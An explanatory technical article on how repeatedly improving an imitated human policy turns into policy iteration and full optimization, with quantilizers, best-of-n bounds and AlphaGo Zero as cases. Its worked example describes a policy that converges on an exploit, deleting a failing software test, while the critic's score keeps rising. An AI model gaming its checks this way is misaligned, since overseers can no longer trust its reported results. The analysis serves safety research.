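# Does Repeatedly Improving on a Human Demonstrator Become Unbounded Optimization?

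## What does it mean to improve slightly on a human demonstrator?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone doing it. Engineers record a driver's steering, a clerk's replies or a chess player's moves, and train a model to predict what the person would do next. The model then behaves much like the person, mistakes included, and has no direct means of doing better. Engineers often add a second component that scores actions. They shift the model's behaviour slightly toward actions that score well, train a new model on the shifted behaviour, and can repeat this as often as they like. It is not obvious whether many small shifts would keep the behaviour close to the person's or amount to an all-out search for high scores.

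Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. People have policies too, because in a given situation they do some things often and others rarely. The original human policy, π0, is the demonstrator's own behaviour. π0 also refers to the model that imitates the demonstrator, though in practice the copy differs somewhat from the original. The simplest way to make the copy is behaviour cloning, which is ordinary supervised learning on pairs of situations and actions. Researchers studying learning from fixed recordings often use it as the baseline to beat, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022).

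The critic is the component that scores actions. It can be a reward formula, a person who approves or disapproves, a reward model (a network that predicts how highly people would rate an output), or a learned estimate of how well things will go later. The value of a situation, V(s), is the total reward expected from there if a given policy chooses every action. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total expected if action a comes first and the same policy chooses every action afterwards. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average.

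In the first improvement on a human, the critic evaluates each action by assuming that the human's policy takes over afterwards. Its value for braking now is an estimate of how well things would go if the driver braked and then drove as usual. Recordings of the driver are direct evidence about this. Selecting only the recordings that ended well would be cruder, because some bad decisions end well by luck, and an action value averages over that luck.

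### Three improvement steps

An improvement step is any change to the policy that makes high-scoring actions more likely. Three versions are common. The formulas leave out the situation s for brevity.

The greedy step always takes the critic's top-scored action:

π1(a) = 1 if a has the highest A(a), and 0 otherwise.

The soft step multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its score and then rescales, so that the probabilities again add up to one:

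π1(a) = π0(a) · exp(h · A(a)) / Z.

Here h is the step size and Z is the rescaling constant. With h = 0, nothing changes. As h grows, the soft step approaches the greedy step restricted to actions the human sometimes takes.

Best-of-n needs no formula to carry out: draw n actions from the policy, score them all, keep the best. It still defines a new policy, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write down its probabilities. If F(a) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and G(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower, then, barring ties,

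π1(a) = F(a)ⁿ − G(a)ⁿ.

An invented case shows how differently these behave. A support clerk answers complaints about late parcels. Ninety times in a hundred the clerk refunds the postage, nine times the clerk telephones the customer, and once, on a bad day, the clerk promises a delivery date that the firm cannot guarantee. Customers rather like promises, so a critic that predicts customer ratings gives the refund 1.0, the call 1.1 and the promise 1.2. (Raw scores will do in place of advantages, since subtracting the same V from all three changes nothing.)

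The greedy step produces a policy that makes the promise to every customer, whereas the clerk made it in one complaint out of a hundred. The average score rises from 1.01 to 1.20. Worse, the greedy step picks the top-ranked action regardless of how far apart the scores are. It would have produced the same policy if the promise had scored 1.101, just above the phone call.

| Policy | Refund | Call | Promise | Average score | KL divergence from the clerk (nats) |
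|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (π0) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Soft step, h = 1 | 89.0% | 9.8% | 1.2% | 1.01 | 0.0006 |
| Soft step, h = 10 | 73.9% | 20.1% | 6.1% | 1.03 | 0.12 |
| Best-of-4 | 65.6% | 30.4% | 3.9% | 1.04 | 0.22 |
| Greedy step | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.20 | 4.61 |

Rankings also flip easily in real systems. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied DQN, a program that learns Atari games by estimating the value of every action. After a single update to the network, the top-scored action changed in roughly 10% of situations. They had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, about 5% of the top actions still changed at each update even though the program's performance had leveled off, so many of these changes did not improve performance. DQN does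 not start from a human demonstrator, and the researchers attribute most of the effect to noise in deep learning. But a variant that widened the gaps between action values changed its top actions substantially less often, as one would expect if near-ties are part of the cause. Even a simple instruction like "take the best action" can change a good part of a policy because of tiny differences in score.

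### How far is "slightly"?

The last column of the table gives the usual yardstick, the KL divergence:

KL(π1 ‖ π0) = Σ π1(a) · log( π1(a) / π0(a) ).

The divergence is the average, over the actions the new policy takes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each action has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The greedy clerk does only one thing, and does it 100 times as often as before, so the divergence is log 100, about 4.6 nats. Identical policies are 0 nats apart. If the new policy ever does something that the human never does, the divergence is infinite. Divergence also adds up over a sequence of decisions. At 0.12 nats per reply, it reaches 12 nats over a hundred replies, so a step that looks slight at one decision may be large over a day's work.

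The soft step produces the policy that maximizes the average advantage minus 1/h times the KL divergence from the policy it started from, called the reference policy. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) sets out this description. In the first step, the reference is the human, and h determines how heavily departures from the reference are penalized relative to gains in score. The paper explains that a strong penalty (small h) can leave useful improvements unrealized, while a weak one (large h) lets the policy move into regions where the critic extrapolates badly.

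For best-of-n, the number of draws also limits how far the new policy can move from the starting policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between them is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four draws and about 5.9 for a thousand. Earlier papers had treated this expression as the exact value, but it can't be exact in general. If the starting policy has two equally likely outputs, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression keeps growing with n. The divergence of the clerk's best-of-4 policy is also well under the bound, at 0.22 nats. Because the bound holds whatever the scores are, an engineer can choose n and know the largest possible divergence beforehand, whereas the greedy step has no comparable setting.

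Best-of-n requires n draws for every decision, which takes a lot of compute. Distillation avoids this by training a model on the improved behaviour until it can reproduce that behaviour in one draw. Beirami and colleagues note that the language model Llama 2 was trained further in this way, on best-of-n outputs. Improvement and distillation can also happen at once. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) includes a form of behaviour cloning that weights each recorded action in proportion to the exponential of its estimated advantage, which amounts to training a model directly toward the soft step. Either way, the result is a new policy of the same kind as the old one, so another improvement step can be applied to it.

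### Why a single step over a human looks safer

A critic that learned from data is reliable only where it had data. For a first step over a human demonstrator this is a manageable problem. The recordings show what the human does and how things turn out when the human carries on, and the critic has to estimate just that. Brandfonbrener and colleagues built a method around this observation. It fits an imitator to the recordings, fits a critic to the recorded policy, takes one improvement step with some restraint on how far it goes, and stops. At no point does the critic have to judge a policy that nobody has demonstrated. (On simulated robot-control tasks, stopping there often beat carrying on.)

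Full optimization requires a much more accurate critic than a small improvement does. A search for the highest score anywhere will find the actions the critic overrates most, which tend to be far from the data, where nothing corrected its errors. Each time an optimizer consults the critic again, it has another chance to find such actions. A single modest step consults the critic once and stays among actions the human takes reasonably often.

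The word "modest" matters there because even a single step can be too long. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) shows what happens when it is. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, answered grade-school mathematics problems, and best-of-n with a learned reward model was used to choose among its answers. Accuracy climbed to 79.3% as n increased, then fell to 71.5% at 512 draws. On a harder set of reasoning tasks, it dropped from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. These declines happened without repetition, with one policy, one critic and one round of selection. With more draws, the selection reached odder answers, some of which scored well for reasons unrelated to being right.

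Their remedy supports that diagnosis. They trained a small network on the model's typical answers, used its prediction error to measure how atypical a new answer was, and subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. With this penalty, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 81.1% at 512 draws, against a peak of 82.6%. So the case for a single step depends on that step staying close to the human, and the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how close it stays.

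### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the idea of staying close to the human into a rule with a provable guarantee. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), describes ranking the actions a human might take by expected utility and picking at random from the top few percent. Taylor called an agent that does this a quantilizer. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top 10% of human actions, with each action weighted by how likely the human is to take it. Setting this fraction, q, to 1 gives plain imitation, and shrinking it toward 0 gives the highest-scoring action the human might take.

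In the clerk's case, the top tenth consists of the promise (1%) and the phone call (9%). A 0.1-quantilizer therefore makes the promise 10% of the time and the phone call 90% of the time.

The guarantee takes three lines. A q-quantilizer keeps actions that make up a share q of the human's behaviour and scales their probabilities up so that they sum to one. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

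π1(a) ≤ π0(a) / q for every a.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including one that neither the critic nor the designers know about. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over the actions:

Σ π1(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a) c(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the human's. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the human's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. If each broken promise costs the firm $1,000, the expected cost per complaint is $10 for the clerk, $100 for the 0.1-quantilizer and $1,000 for the greedy policy.

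Taylor also proved that no rule can score higher while guaranteeing this limit on cost. If a policy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as the human does, it breaks the limit when the hidden cost lies entirely in that action. Each action's probability is therefore capped at 1/q times the human's, and the way to get the highest score under these caps is to fill them from the top of the ranking down, which is quantilizing. Best-of-n satisfies a similar inequality. It can select an action only if that action is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's original probability, so the expected cost is at most n times the human's. KL divergence doesn't always track this cost, because it measures how much the behaviour has changed and not whether the change did harm. In the table, best-of-4 is further from the clerk in KL divergence than the soft step with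 h = 10, yet it makes fewer of the costly promises.

The guarantee is relative to the human, so even if the human rarely causes disasters, ten times that rate may still be too high. It also assumes that the hidden effects are harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, derives a bound for actions that can also have hidden benefits. Suppose the hidden effects of the human's actions average no worse than −k, and no single action has a hidden benefit above c. A q-quantilizer's hidden effects then average no worse than −k/q − c(1 − q)/q, which is −10k − 9c for q = 0.1. If c has no limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee, because the human's large hidden harms may be offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. MIRI mentions the same weakness, along with poor behaviour when the agent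 quantilizes repeatedly.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than the full optimizers on all three tasks. A 0.01-quantilizer also did clearly better than plain imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizing did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks (a car between two hills, and video pinball). Small samples could be part of the reason, since the top 1% of 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. These results favour limited improvement over full optimization, but they are weak evidence on whether limited improvement is better than none.

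### What "bounded" means

All of these guarantees cover a single improvement step from π0. A round is one improvement step followed by distillation, and πk is the policy after k rounds. A procedure is bounded if the policy's departure from the original human policy never exceeds a fixed limit, however many rounds are run. In terms of KL divergence, this means there is a number B such that KL(πk ‖ π0) ≤ B for every k.

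Such a bound can be too loose to be useful. Whatever the procedure, no policy over the clerk's three replies can be further than log 100 from the clerk, and the policy that always promises is exactly that far away. For page-long outputs, the corresponding limit is thousands of nats. A bound restrains the procedure only if it is well below the distance from the demonstrator to the critic's optimum, the policy that the critic scores highest whether or not people would endorse it.

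Engineers could try three obvious safeguards. They can cap the number of rounds at, say, three. They can make each round change the policy less than the one before. Or they can penalize distance from the original human policy, π0, in every round, rather than distance from the previous round's policy.

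## Why is repeating the step the same as policy iteration?

All of these safeguards act on a loop that Ronald Howard published in 1960, long before the idea of running it on an imitated human. His algorithm, policy iteration, is a method for finding the best possible policy, and it can start from any policy. Repeated improvement on a demonstrator is the same algorithm if it starts from the human's policy and the critic learns the new policy's values after every round.

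### Evaluate, improve, repeat

Howard's method, policy iteration, applies to a system that moves among a finite number of situations, when the planner knows the probability of each outcome. His examples, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), included a toymaker's production choices and the best time to replace a car. The planner first computes the current policy's values V(s) by solving a set of linear equations, one per situation. Then, in every situation, the planner computes Q(s, a) for each action and switches to the action with the highest Q(s, a). The new policy has different values, so the planner repeats both steps until no switch would help.

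Howard proved that every pass raises the average reward unless the policy is already the best one, and that the passes come to an end. Usually there are very few of them. A problem with 50 situations and 50 actions in each has about 10⁸⁵ possible policies, and policy iteration finds the best in a handful of passes. On a model of economic growth with 1,000 situations, which the survey uses as a test, it takes 11. Value iteration, an older method that looks one decision further ahead on each pass, takes 567. The difference comes from the evaluation, which carries the consequences of a change through every situation at once. (Contrived problems exist on which the number of passes grows exponentially.)

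Improving on a human demonstrator has the same parts. The imitator π0 is the starting policy. The evaluation step fits a critic to what happens when the current policy continues, and the improvement step can be any of those described earlier. Distillation is not a separate step in Howard's method because he could write a new policy as a table with one row per situation. Nobody can write such a table for every Go position or every customer's email, so a large system records its new policy by distillation, which has to generalize from a sample of situations.

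The procedure uses the human's policy only once, as the starting policy in round one. From round two onwards, the critic evaluates the model's own behaviour.

### The policy improvement theorem

The policy improvement theorem shows that the new policy is at least as good as the old one. This isn't obvious, because the planner rates each action by assuming that the old policy takes over afterwards, and then changes the policy everywhere, which makes the assumption false.

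Let V0 and Q0 be the values under the old policy π0, and V1 the values under the new policy π1. Suppose that in every situation s the new policy's choice is at least as good on average as the old policy's, by the old values:

Σ π1(a | s) · Q0(s, a) ≥ V0(s) for every s.

Then the new policy is at least as good from every starting point:

V1(s) ≥ V0(s) for every s.

The proof, which the chapter *Dynamic Programming* in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook gives line by line, replaces the old policy with the new one a single decision at a time. Start in s and let π1 choose. Let r1, r2, … be the rewards that follow and s1, s2, … the situations reached, with E for the average over everything that might happen. Leaving out discounting,

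V0(s) ≤ E[ r1 + V0(s1) ]

≤ E[ r1 + r2 + V0(s2) ]

≤ E[ r1 + r2 + r3 + V0(s3) ]

and so on, up to V1(s).

On the far left, the old policy makes every decision. On the right of the first line, the new policy makes the first decision and the old policy makes the rest, which by supposition is no worse. The second line applies the same supposition at s1, whatever situation that is, so the old policy takes over one decision later. Each further line postpones the takeover by another decision. Once it has been postponed to the end of the task, the new policy makes every decision, and the total reward is V1(s). If the supposed inequality is strict in some situation, the first line is also strict there, so the new policy is strictly better from that situation.

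The argument holds only if the task eventually ends or rewards are discounted, which shrinks later rewards until the leftover V0 term stops mattering. Q0 must also be the true action value of the old policy.

The greedy step meets the supposition. The soft step does too, because moving probability toward higher scores can't lower the average score. Best-of-n also meets it, since the best of several draws is on average at least as good as one draw, and so does a quantilizer, since the top tenth of the human's actions can't average less than all of them. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues, 2024) calls a step a greedification operator if it satisfies the supposition and gives a strict gain somewhere unless the policy is already greedy. The paper lists best-of-n and a version of the soft step as examples.

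The supposition sets no minimum size for the gain. A step that raises the average score by a thousandth of a point in one situation is an improvement step in the theorem's sense. A procedure that acts only slightly better than the person it copies is therefore still policy iteration in this general form. However, Oren, van der Vaart and colleagues prove that a policy can improve at every round and still level off below the optimum if the improvements shrink quickly enough.

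When every step is greedy, improvement stops only at an optimal policy. If a greedy step yields no gain in any situation, the policy already takes the best action in every situation, judged by its own values, which is the defining property of an optimal policy. Until then, each round produces a strictly better policy, so no policy can repeat. A finite problem has a finite number of policies that always take the same action in a given situation, so improvement must end after a finite number of rounds.

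### A plan the human almost never completes

A made-up example task has three decision points, A, B and C. At A, the human finishes with a reward of 1 half the time and otherwise goes on to B. At B, the human goes on to C 10% of the time and otherwise stops with no reward. At C, the human takes a reward of 10 on 10% of visits and otherwise leaves with nothing. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

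Working backwards, C is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to this human, and B is worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. At A, finishing is worth 1 and going on is worth 0.1, so A is worth 0.55.

Round one takes the greedy step against these values. At C, collecting (10) beats leaving (0). At B, moving on (1) beats stopping (0). At A, finishing (1) beats going on (0.1), because these values assume a policy that will most likely stop at B. The new policy finishes at A every time, so A is now worth 1.

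Then the critic evaluates the new policy. This policy would always move on at B and collect at C, so moving on at A is now worth 10, and the policy from round two does so.

| Policy | At A | At B | At C | "Go on" is worth | A is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (π0) | finish 50%, go on 50% | move on 10% | collect 10% | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| After round one (π1) | finish | move on | collect | 10 | 1 |
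| After round two (π2) | go on | move on | collect | 10 | 10 |

A third round changes nothing. π2 always follows a plan that the human completes in 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5% of attempts, or one in 200.

After round one, the policy looks more cautious than the human. It always takes the safe reward, which the human took half the time, and its KL divergence from the human over the whole task is log 2, or 0.69 nats. An engineer watching it work would not see the changes at B and C, because the policy never goes there. After round two, the divergence rises to log 200, about 5.3 nats. Each round only picked the best action on the assumption that the current policy would be followed afterwards.

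Soft steps reach the same plan more gradually. With h = 1, the value of A starts at 0.55 and rises to 1.38, 6.43 and 9.999 over three rounds. The probability of going on from A first falls from 50% to 29%, because the human's continuation makes going on look bad, then rises to 60% and finally to more than 99.9%.

Making the plan longer doesn't help much either. With five places like B in a row, the human would complete the plan once in two million attempts. Greedy policy iteration would still find it in two rounds, because any positive value at the far end makes moving on better than stopping.

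### Tree search as the improvement step

The best-known system built on this loop is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. For each position, its neural network outputs a probability for every move (the policy) and an estimate of who will win (the critic). Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search that simulates 1,600 lines of play. The search at first favors moves to which the network gives a high probability, and increasingly favors moves that have turned out well in earlier simulations. A move's share of the simulations becomes its probability in the improved policy.

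*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as "a policy iteration procedure". The program uses search to play against itself. Engineers then train the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's (distillation) and its winner estimates closer to the games' actual results (re-evaluation). The search uses the updated network in the next games. Performance "improves by a small amount" in each iteration (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). After three days and 4.9 million games, the program, which had begun with random moves, won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

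A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, playing the network's most probable move, it rated 3,055. Search was still adding over 2,000 points at the end of training, so the network alone fell far short of the improved policy. But 3,055 is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion two years earlier using search and 176 graphics processors. Distillation had given a network that doesn't look ahead most of the playing strength that AlphaGo Fan reached with search.

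AlphaGo Zero had no human demonstrator, but its sister program AlphaGo Master began by imitating human games and then trained with the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Master beat leading professionals 60–0 online and was rated 4,858. It also had hand-built features that AlphaGo Zero lacked, so comparing the two programs' ratings doesn't isolate the effect of the starting policy. Silver and colleagues separately trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design only to imitate expert games. This network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

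Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) independently developed the same loop in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and named it expert iteration. The network is the apprentice and the tree search is the expert. In each round, the apprentice plays games against itself, the expert searches from positions sampled from those games, and a new apprentice learns to imitate the expert. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next searches. They tested the method on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

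The first apprentice learned from an ordinary tree search and became about as strong as its teacher, winning 87 of 162 games against it. With this apprentice guiding it, the search won 97% of games against the ordinary search, while doubling the number of simulations gave a win rate of 56%. Later in training, the apprentices, which play without search, comfortably beat the experts of earlier rounds. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer champion, with 10,000 simulations per move on each side.

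Anthony and colleagues also locate their method between two older ones. If the expert is a simple Monte Carlo search, which tries each move and plays the game out, the method becomes a version of policy iteration. If the expert never improves, a variant of the method that keeps all its earlier data reduces to DAgger, a standard algorithm for imitation. So the same code either imitates or optimizes, depending on whether the latest apprentice goes back into the expert. (Capability amplification, a proposal in which a person assisted by copies of the model replaces the tree search, has the same structure.)

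### How search stays near the current network

Tree search doesn't simply take the highest-scored move, so one might hope that something in it restrains the loop. Something does, though only within a round. In AlphaGo Zero's family of programs, each simulation tries the move with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here π is the network's current policy, N is the number of simulations so far, n(a) is the number that tried move a, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network finds likely and that the search has seldom tried. DeepMind's researchers had designed this rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the resulting shares of simulations approximate the solution to a problem that nobody had deliberately posed. The solution is the policy y that maximizes

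Σ y(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ y).

This is close to the soft step's objective, which is the average score minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The exact solution is y(a) = λ · π(a) / (α − Q(a)), with α set so that the probabilities add to one. Grill and colleagues prove that each new simulation goes to a move whose share of the simulations so far is no greater than its probability under this solution. This pulls the shares toward the solution.

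The penalty is weaker than it looks because its divergence runs in the opposite direction from the soft step's. It mainly penalizes dropping what the network already does, and penalizes only lightly taking up something the network rarely does. In the earlier example, a soft step with h = 10 has a penalty weight of 0.1, and the support clerk makes the undeliverable promise 6.1% of the time. With the same weight on the reversed divergence, the clerk makes it 46.7% of the time.

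The weight also shrinks as the search runs longer. It is λ = c · √N / (|A| + N), where N is the number of simulations and |A| is the number of available moves. Once simulations outnumber moves, it falls roughly as 1/√N. With 18 moves and c = 1, it is 0.104 after 50 simulations and 0.014 after 5,000. With more computation, the step relies less on the network and more on the critic. Grill and colleagues point out that removing the penalty gives the original form of policy iteration.

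For repeated improvement, the most important detail is that π is the network as it stands in that round. After distillation, the network has learned the improved policy, so the next search penalizes departures from that policy. No term in the loop refers to π0. If the clerk's policy goes through three steps, each with a penalty weight of 0.1, the share of promises rises from 1% to 47%, then 77%, then 91%.

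### What the match depends on

Real systems only approximate Howard's algorithm, so the theorem applies to them only as far as the approximation is good. Even the improvement step can fail. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) explains that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, is not guaranteed to improve its policy when it runs few simulations per move. A newer family of search methods, the Gumbel variants, restores the guarantee by changing how the search picks and eliminates candidate moves. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), few tree-search methods provably improve on the network's own policy, and many serve mainly as heuristics. In Grill and colleagues' tests on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a search with five simulations per move did much worse than a variant that computed the penalized solution exactly, but the two were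 comparable from about 24 simulations.

The engineer has to refit the critic to each new policy. In the A-B-C task, if the engineer keeps using the critic fitted to the human, "go on" still scores 0.1 from round two onward, and the greedy policy keeps finishing at A. The second jump comes entirely from re-evaluation. Many language-model systems use a fixed reward model, and repetition works differently in them. An updated critic must also be accurate. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) ties the guarantee to exact evaluation, whereas practical systems evaluate approximately. If the critic predicted a reward of 10 at C but the true reward were 0, the round-two policy would give up a certain reward of 1 and get nothing.

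Distillation can lose what the improvement step gained. The theorem covers the improved policy, but the next round starts from a distilled copy of it. Anthony and colleagues cite an earlier project on Atari games in which the network fell well short of the search it imitated, even after training on 800,000 of the search's moves. To guard against bad copies, DeepMind's team had each new network play 400 games, with search, against the best network so far. The new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55% of the games. Anthony and colleagues found no need for such a test in Hex.

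Coverage is the easiest requirement to overlook. The human in the A-B-C task reaches C in 5% of attempts, so the original recordings contain some evidence about it. The policy from round one always finishes at A. New recordings of it starting from A would contain no visits to B or C, so the critic could not learn from them that "go on" is now worth 10. To get that evidence, someone has to start the policy at B, make it try actions it doesn't favour, or use a simulator.

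Soft steps and best-of-n also never find an action to which the current policy gives probability zero, however good it is.

When coverage is partial, the loop still optimizes, but only in the situations it can update. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues prove that the best update restricted to certain situations solves a smaller decision problem, in which the old policy still acts in all the others. Suppose engineers can update the policy at A and B but not at C. The human's habits then persist at C, so C stays worth 1. Continuing from A is therefore never worth more than 1, the same as finishing, and the value of A stops at 1.

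Game programmers deliberately close such gaps. AlphaGo Zero mixes random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the network's move probabilities at the start of every search, so that any legal move may be tried. The search rule in Hex tries every available move at least once, so the apprentice never rules one out completely.

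## Where does the repetition end if nothing holds it back?

The loop is easiest to follow to its end when the critic never changes. Suppose engineers fit a score A(a) once, freeze it, and take one soft step of size h after another, each from the previous iterate. Suppose also that distillation copies every improved policy perfectly. The first two rounds give

π1(a) = π0(a) · exp(h · A(a)) / Z1

π2(a) = π1(a) · exp(h · A(a)) / Z2 = π0(a) · exp(2h · A(a)) / (Z1 · Z2).

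Each further round multiplies by the same exponential, so after k rounds

πk(a) = π0(a) · exp(k · h · A(a)) / Z,

where Z once more makes the probabilities add up to one. The number of rounds and the step size appear only as a product, k · h, which is the cumulative step size. Eight steps of size 1 therefore produce exactly the same policy as a single step of size 8.

Comparing two actions, a and b, shows where the policy is heading, because Z cancels:

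πk(a) / πk(b) = π0(a) / π0(b) · exp(k · h · (A(a) − A(b))).

If a scores higher than b, this ratio grows exponentially, however strongly the human preferred b. All the probability ends up on the highest-scoring action among those the human ever takes. The human's relative preferences survive only among actions tied for the top score, which keep the proportions in which the human took them.

### An exploit the human almost never uses

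Take a made-up case with three actions. The ordinary action has a human probability of 0.90, a score of 0 and a true value of 0. The good action has a probability of 0.099, and both its score and its true value are 1. The exploit has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 2, but its true value is −10. (If the critic counts passing software tests, an exploit might be to delete the test that fails.) With h = 1, the closed form gives:

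| Rounds | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Critic's average score | True value | KL divergence from the human (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 1 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.166 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.110 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 27.3% | 60.4% | 12.3% | 0.85 | −0.62 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.6% | 1.56 | −5.46 | 4.18 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 96.8% | 1.97 | −9.65 | 6.62 |

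The first round nearly doubles the true value, because the good action gains 13 percentage points and the exploit only half a point. The second round erases most of that improvement, and after the third the policy is much worse than the human. The critic's average score rises throughout, so an engineer who tracks only the score would miss the decline.

The exploit's rarity does not delay it for long. Its odds against the good action start at 1 to 99 and grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, each round, so it overtakes the good action in round five. If the human used the exploit once in a million actions instead of once in a thousand, it would overtake in round twelve, seven rounds later.

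Other improvement steps lead to the same result when repeated. A 0.1-quantilizer takes the exploit 1% of the time after one round, 10% after two and always after three, because keeping the top tenth three times amounts to keeping the top thousandth. Its guaranteed limit on expected cost rises from 10 times the human's to 100 times and then 1,000 times. Best-of-n also compounds. The best of four draws, each the best of four, is the best of sixteen, so six rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-4,096, which picks the exploit 98% of the time.

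### What "unbounded" means

No quantity in the table grows without limit. The KL divergence levels off at log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In general, if p is the human's total probability of taking one of the top-scored actions, the divergence rises toward log(1/p) and never exceeds it, so the loop is bounded under a literal reading of the definition.

But log(1/p) is the distance from the human to the critic's optimum, so this bound doesn't keep the loop from reaching that optimum. "Unbounded optimization" here means that the loop doesn't stop before it reaches the best-scored behaviour available to it.

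An action is available only if the starting policy sometimes takes it, because soft steps cannot introduce new actions. If the human's probability of the exploit were exactly 0, the same loop would settle on the good action, 2.3 nats from the human, and cause no harm.

This limit on support (the set of actions with positive probability) is much weaker for a trained imitator than for the person. A language model turns its internal scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which never outputs an exact zero. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model therefore gives some probability to every finite text that its generation rules permit. An exploit that the human would never use might have a probability of one in a trillion in the copy. Under the formula, the final divergence would then be 27.6 nats, and the exploit would overtake the good action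 in round 26. But the formula assumes that the critic scores every action in every round. A real system scores only the actions it samples, and it is unlikely ever to sample one that rare.

### When the critic re-evaluates each policy

In policy iteration proper, the advantages change from round to round. The same substitution still works, except that the exponent becomes a running total:

πk(a | s) = π0(a | s) · exp( h · [A0(s, a) + A1(s, a) + … + Ak−1(s, a)] ) / Z(s).

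Here Ai is the advantage under the policy of round i. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021) give this form in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* for a policy that starts uniformly random. In the A-B-C task, the running total for "go on" started negative, and later positive advantages had to outweigh that.

This procedure belongs to a family called policy mirror descent, whose members differ in how they measure distance from the current policy. The KL version, which takes soft steps, is also called natural policy gradient. Mathematicians have proved that it converges to an optimal policy if the critic is exact and the starting policy gives every action some probability.

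Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, gives a guarantee for a constant step size. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t decisions ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Then

optimal value − value of πk ≤ [ D / (h(1 − γ)) + 1 / (1 − γ)² ] / (k + 1).

The human's policy affects the guarantee only through D, the KL divergence of an optimal policy from the starting one, averaged over the situations that the optimal policy visits. Suppose γ = 0.9 and h = 1, and the human takes the optimal action once in a thousand times in every situation. D is then 6.9, and the loop is guaranteed to come within 0.1 of the optimum after about 1,700 rounds. If the human takes the optimal action once in a million times, the guarantee takes about 2,400 rounds. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the optimal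 action becomes rarer in the human's policy, and the value the loop finally reaches stays the same.

Larger steps speed this up. Xiao also proves that if each step is 1/γ times as large as the last, the remaining gap shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. *Optimal Convergence Rate for Exact Policy Mirror Descent* (Johnson, Pike-Burke and Rebeschini, 2023) sharpens this result by adapting the step size to the current policy. To sketch the proof, let gk be the largest gap, over all situations, between the optimal value and the value of πk.

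Valuing an action with πk in charge afterwards, instead of the optimal policy, understates its worth by at most γ · gk, because the difference begins one decision later. The greedy action by these values therefore falls short of the optimal value by at most γ · gk. The soft step falls short of the greedy action by at most log(1/p)/h, where p is now the probability that πk already gave the greedy action. By the policy improvement theorem, the new policy is worth at least what the old values promised for its choices. Putting these together,

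gk+1 ≤ γ · gk + log(1/p) / h, with p taken in the situation where it is smallest.

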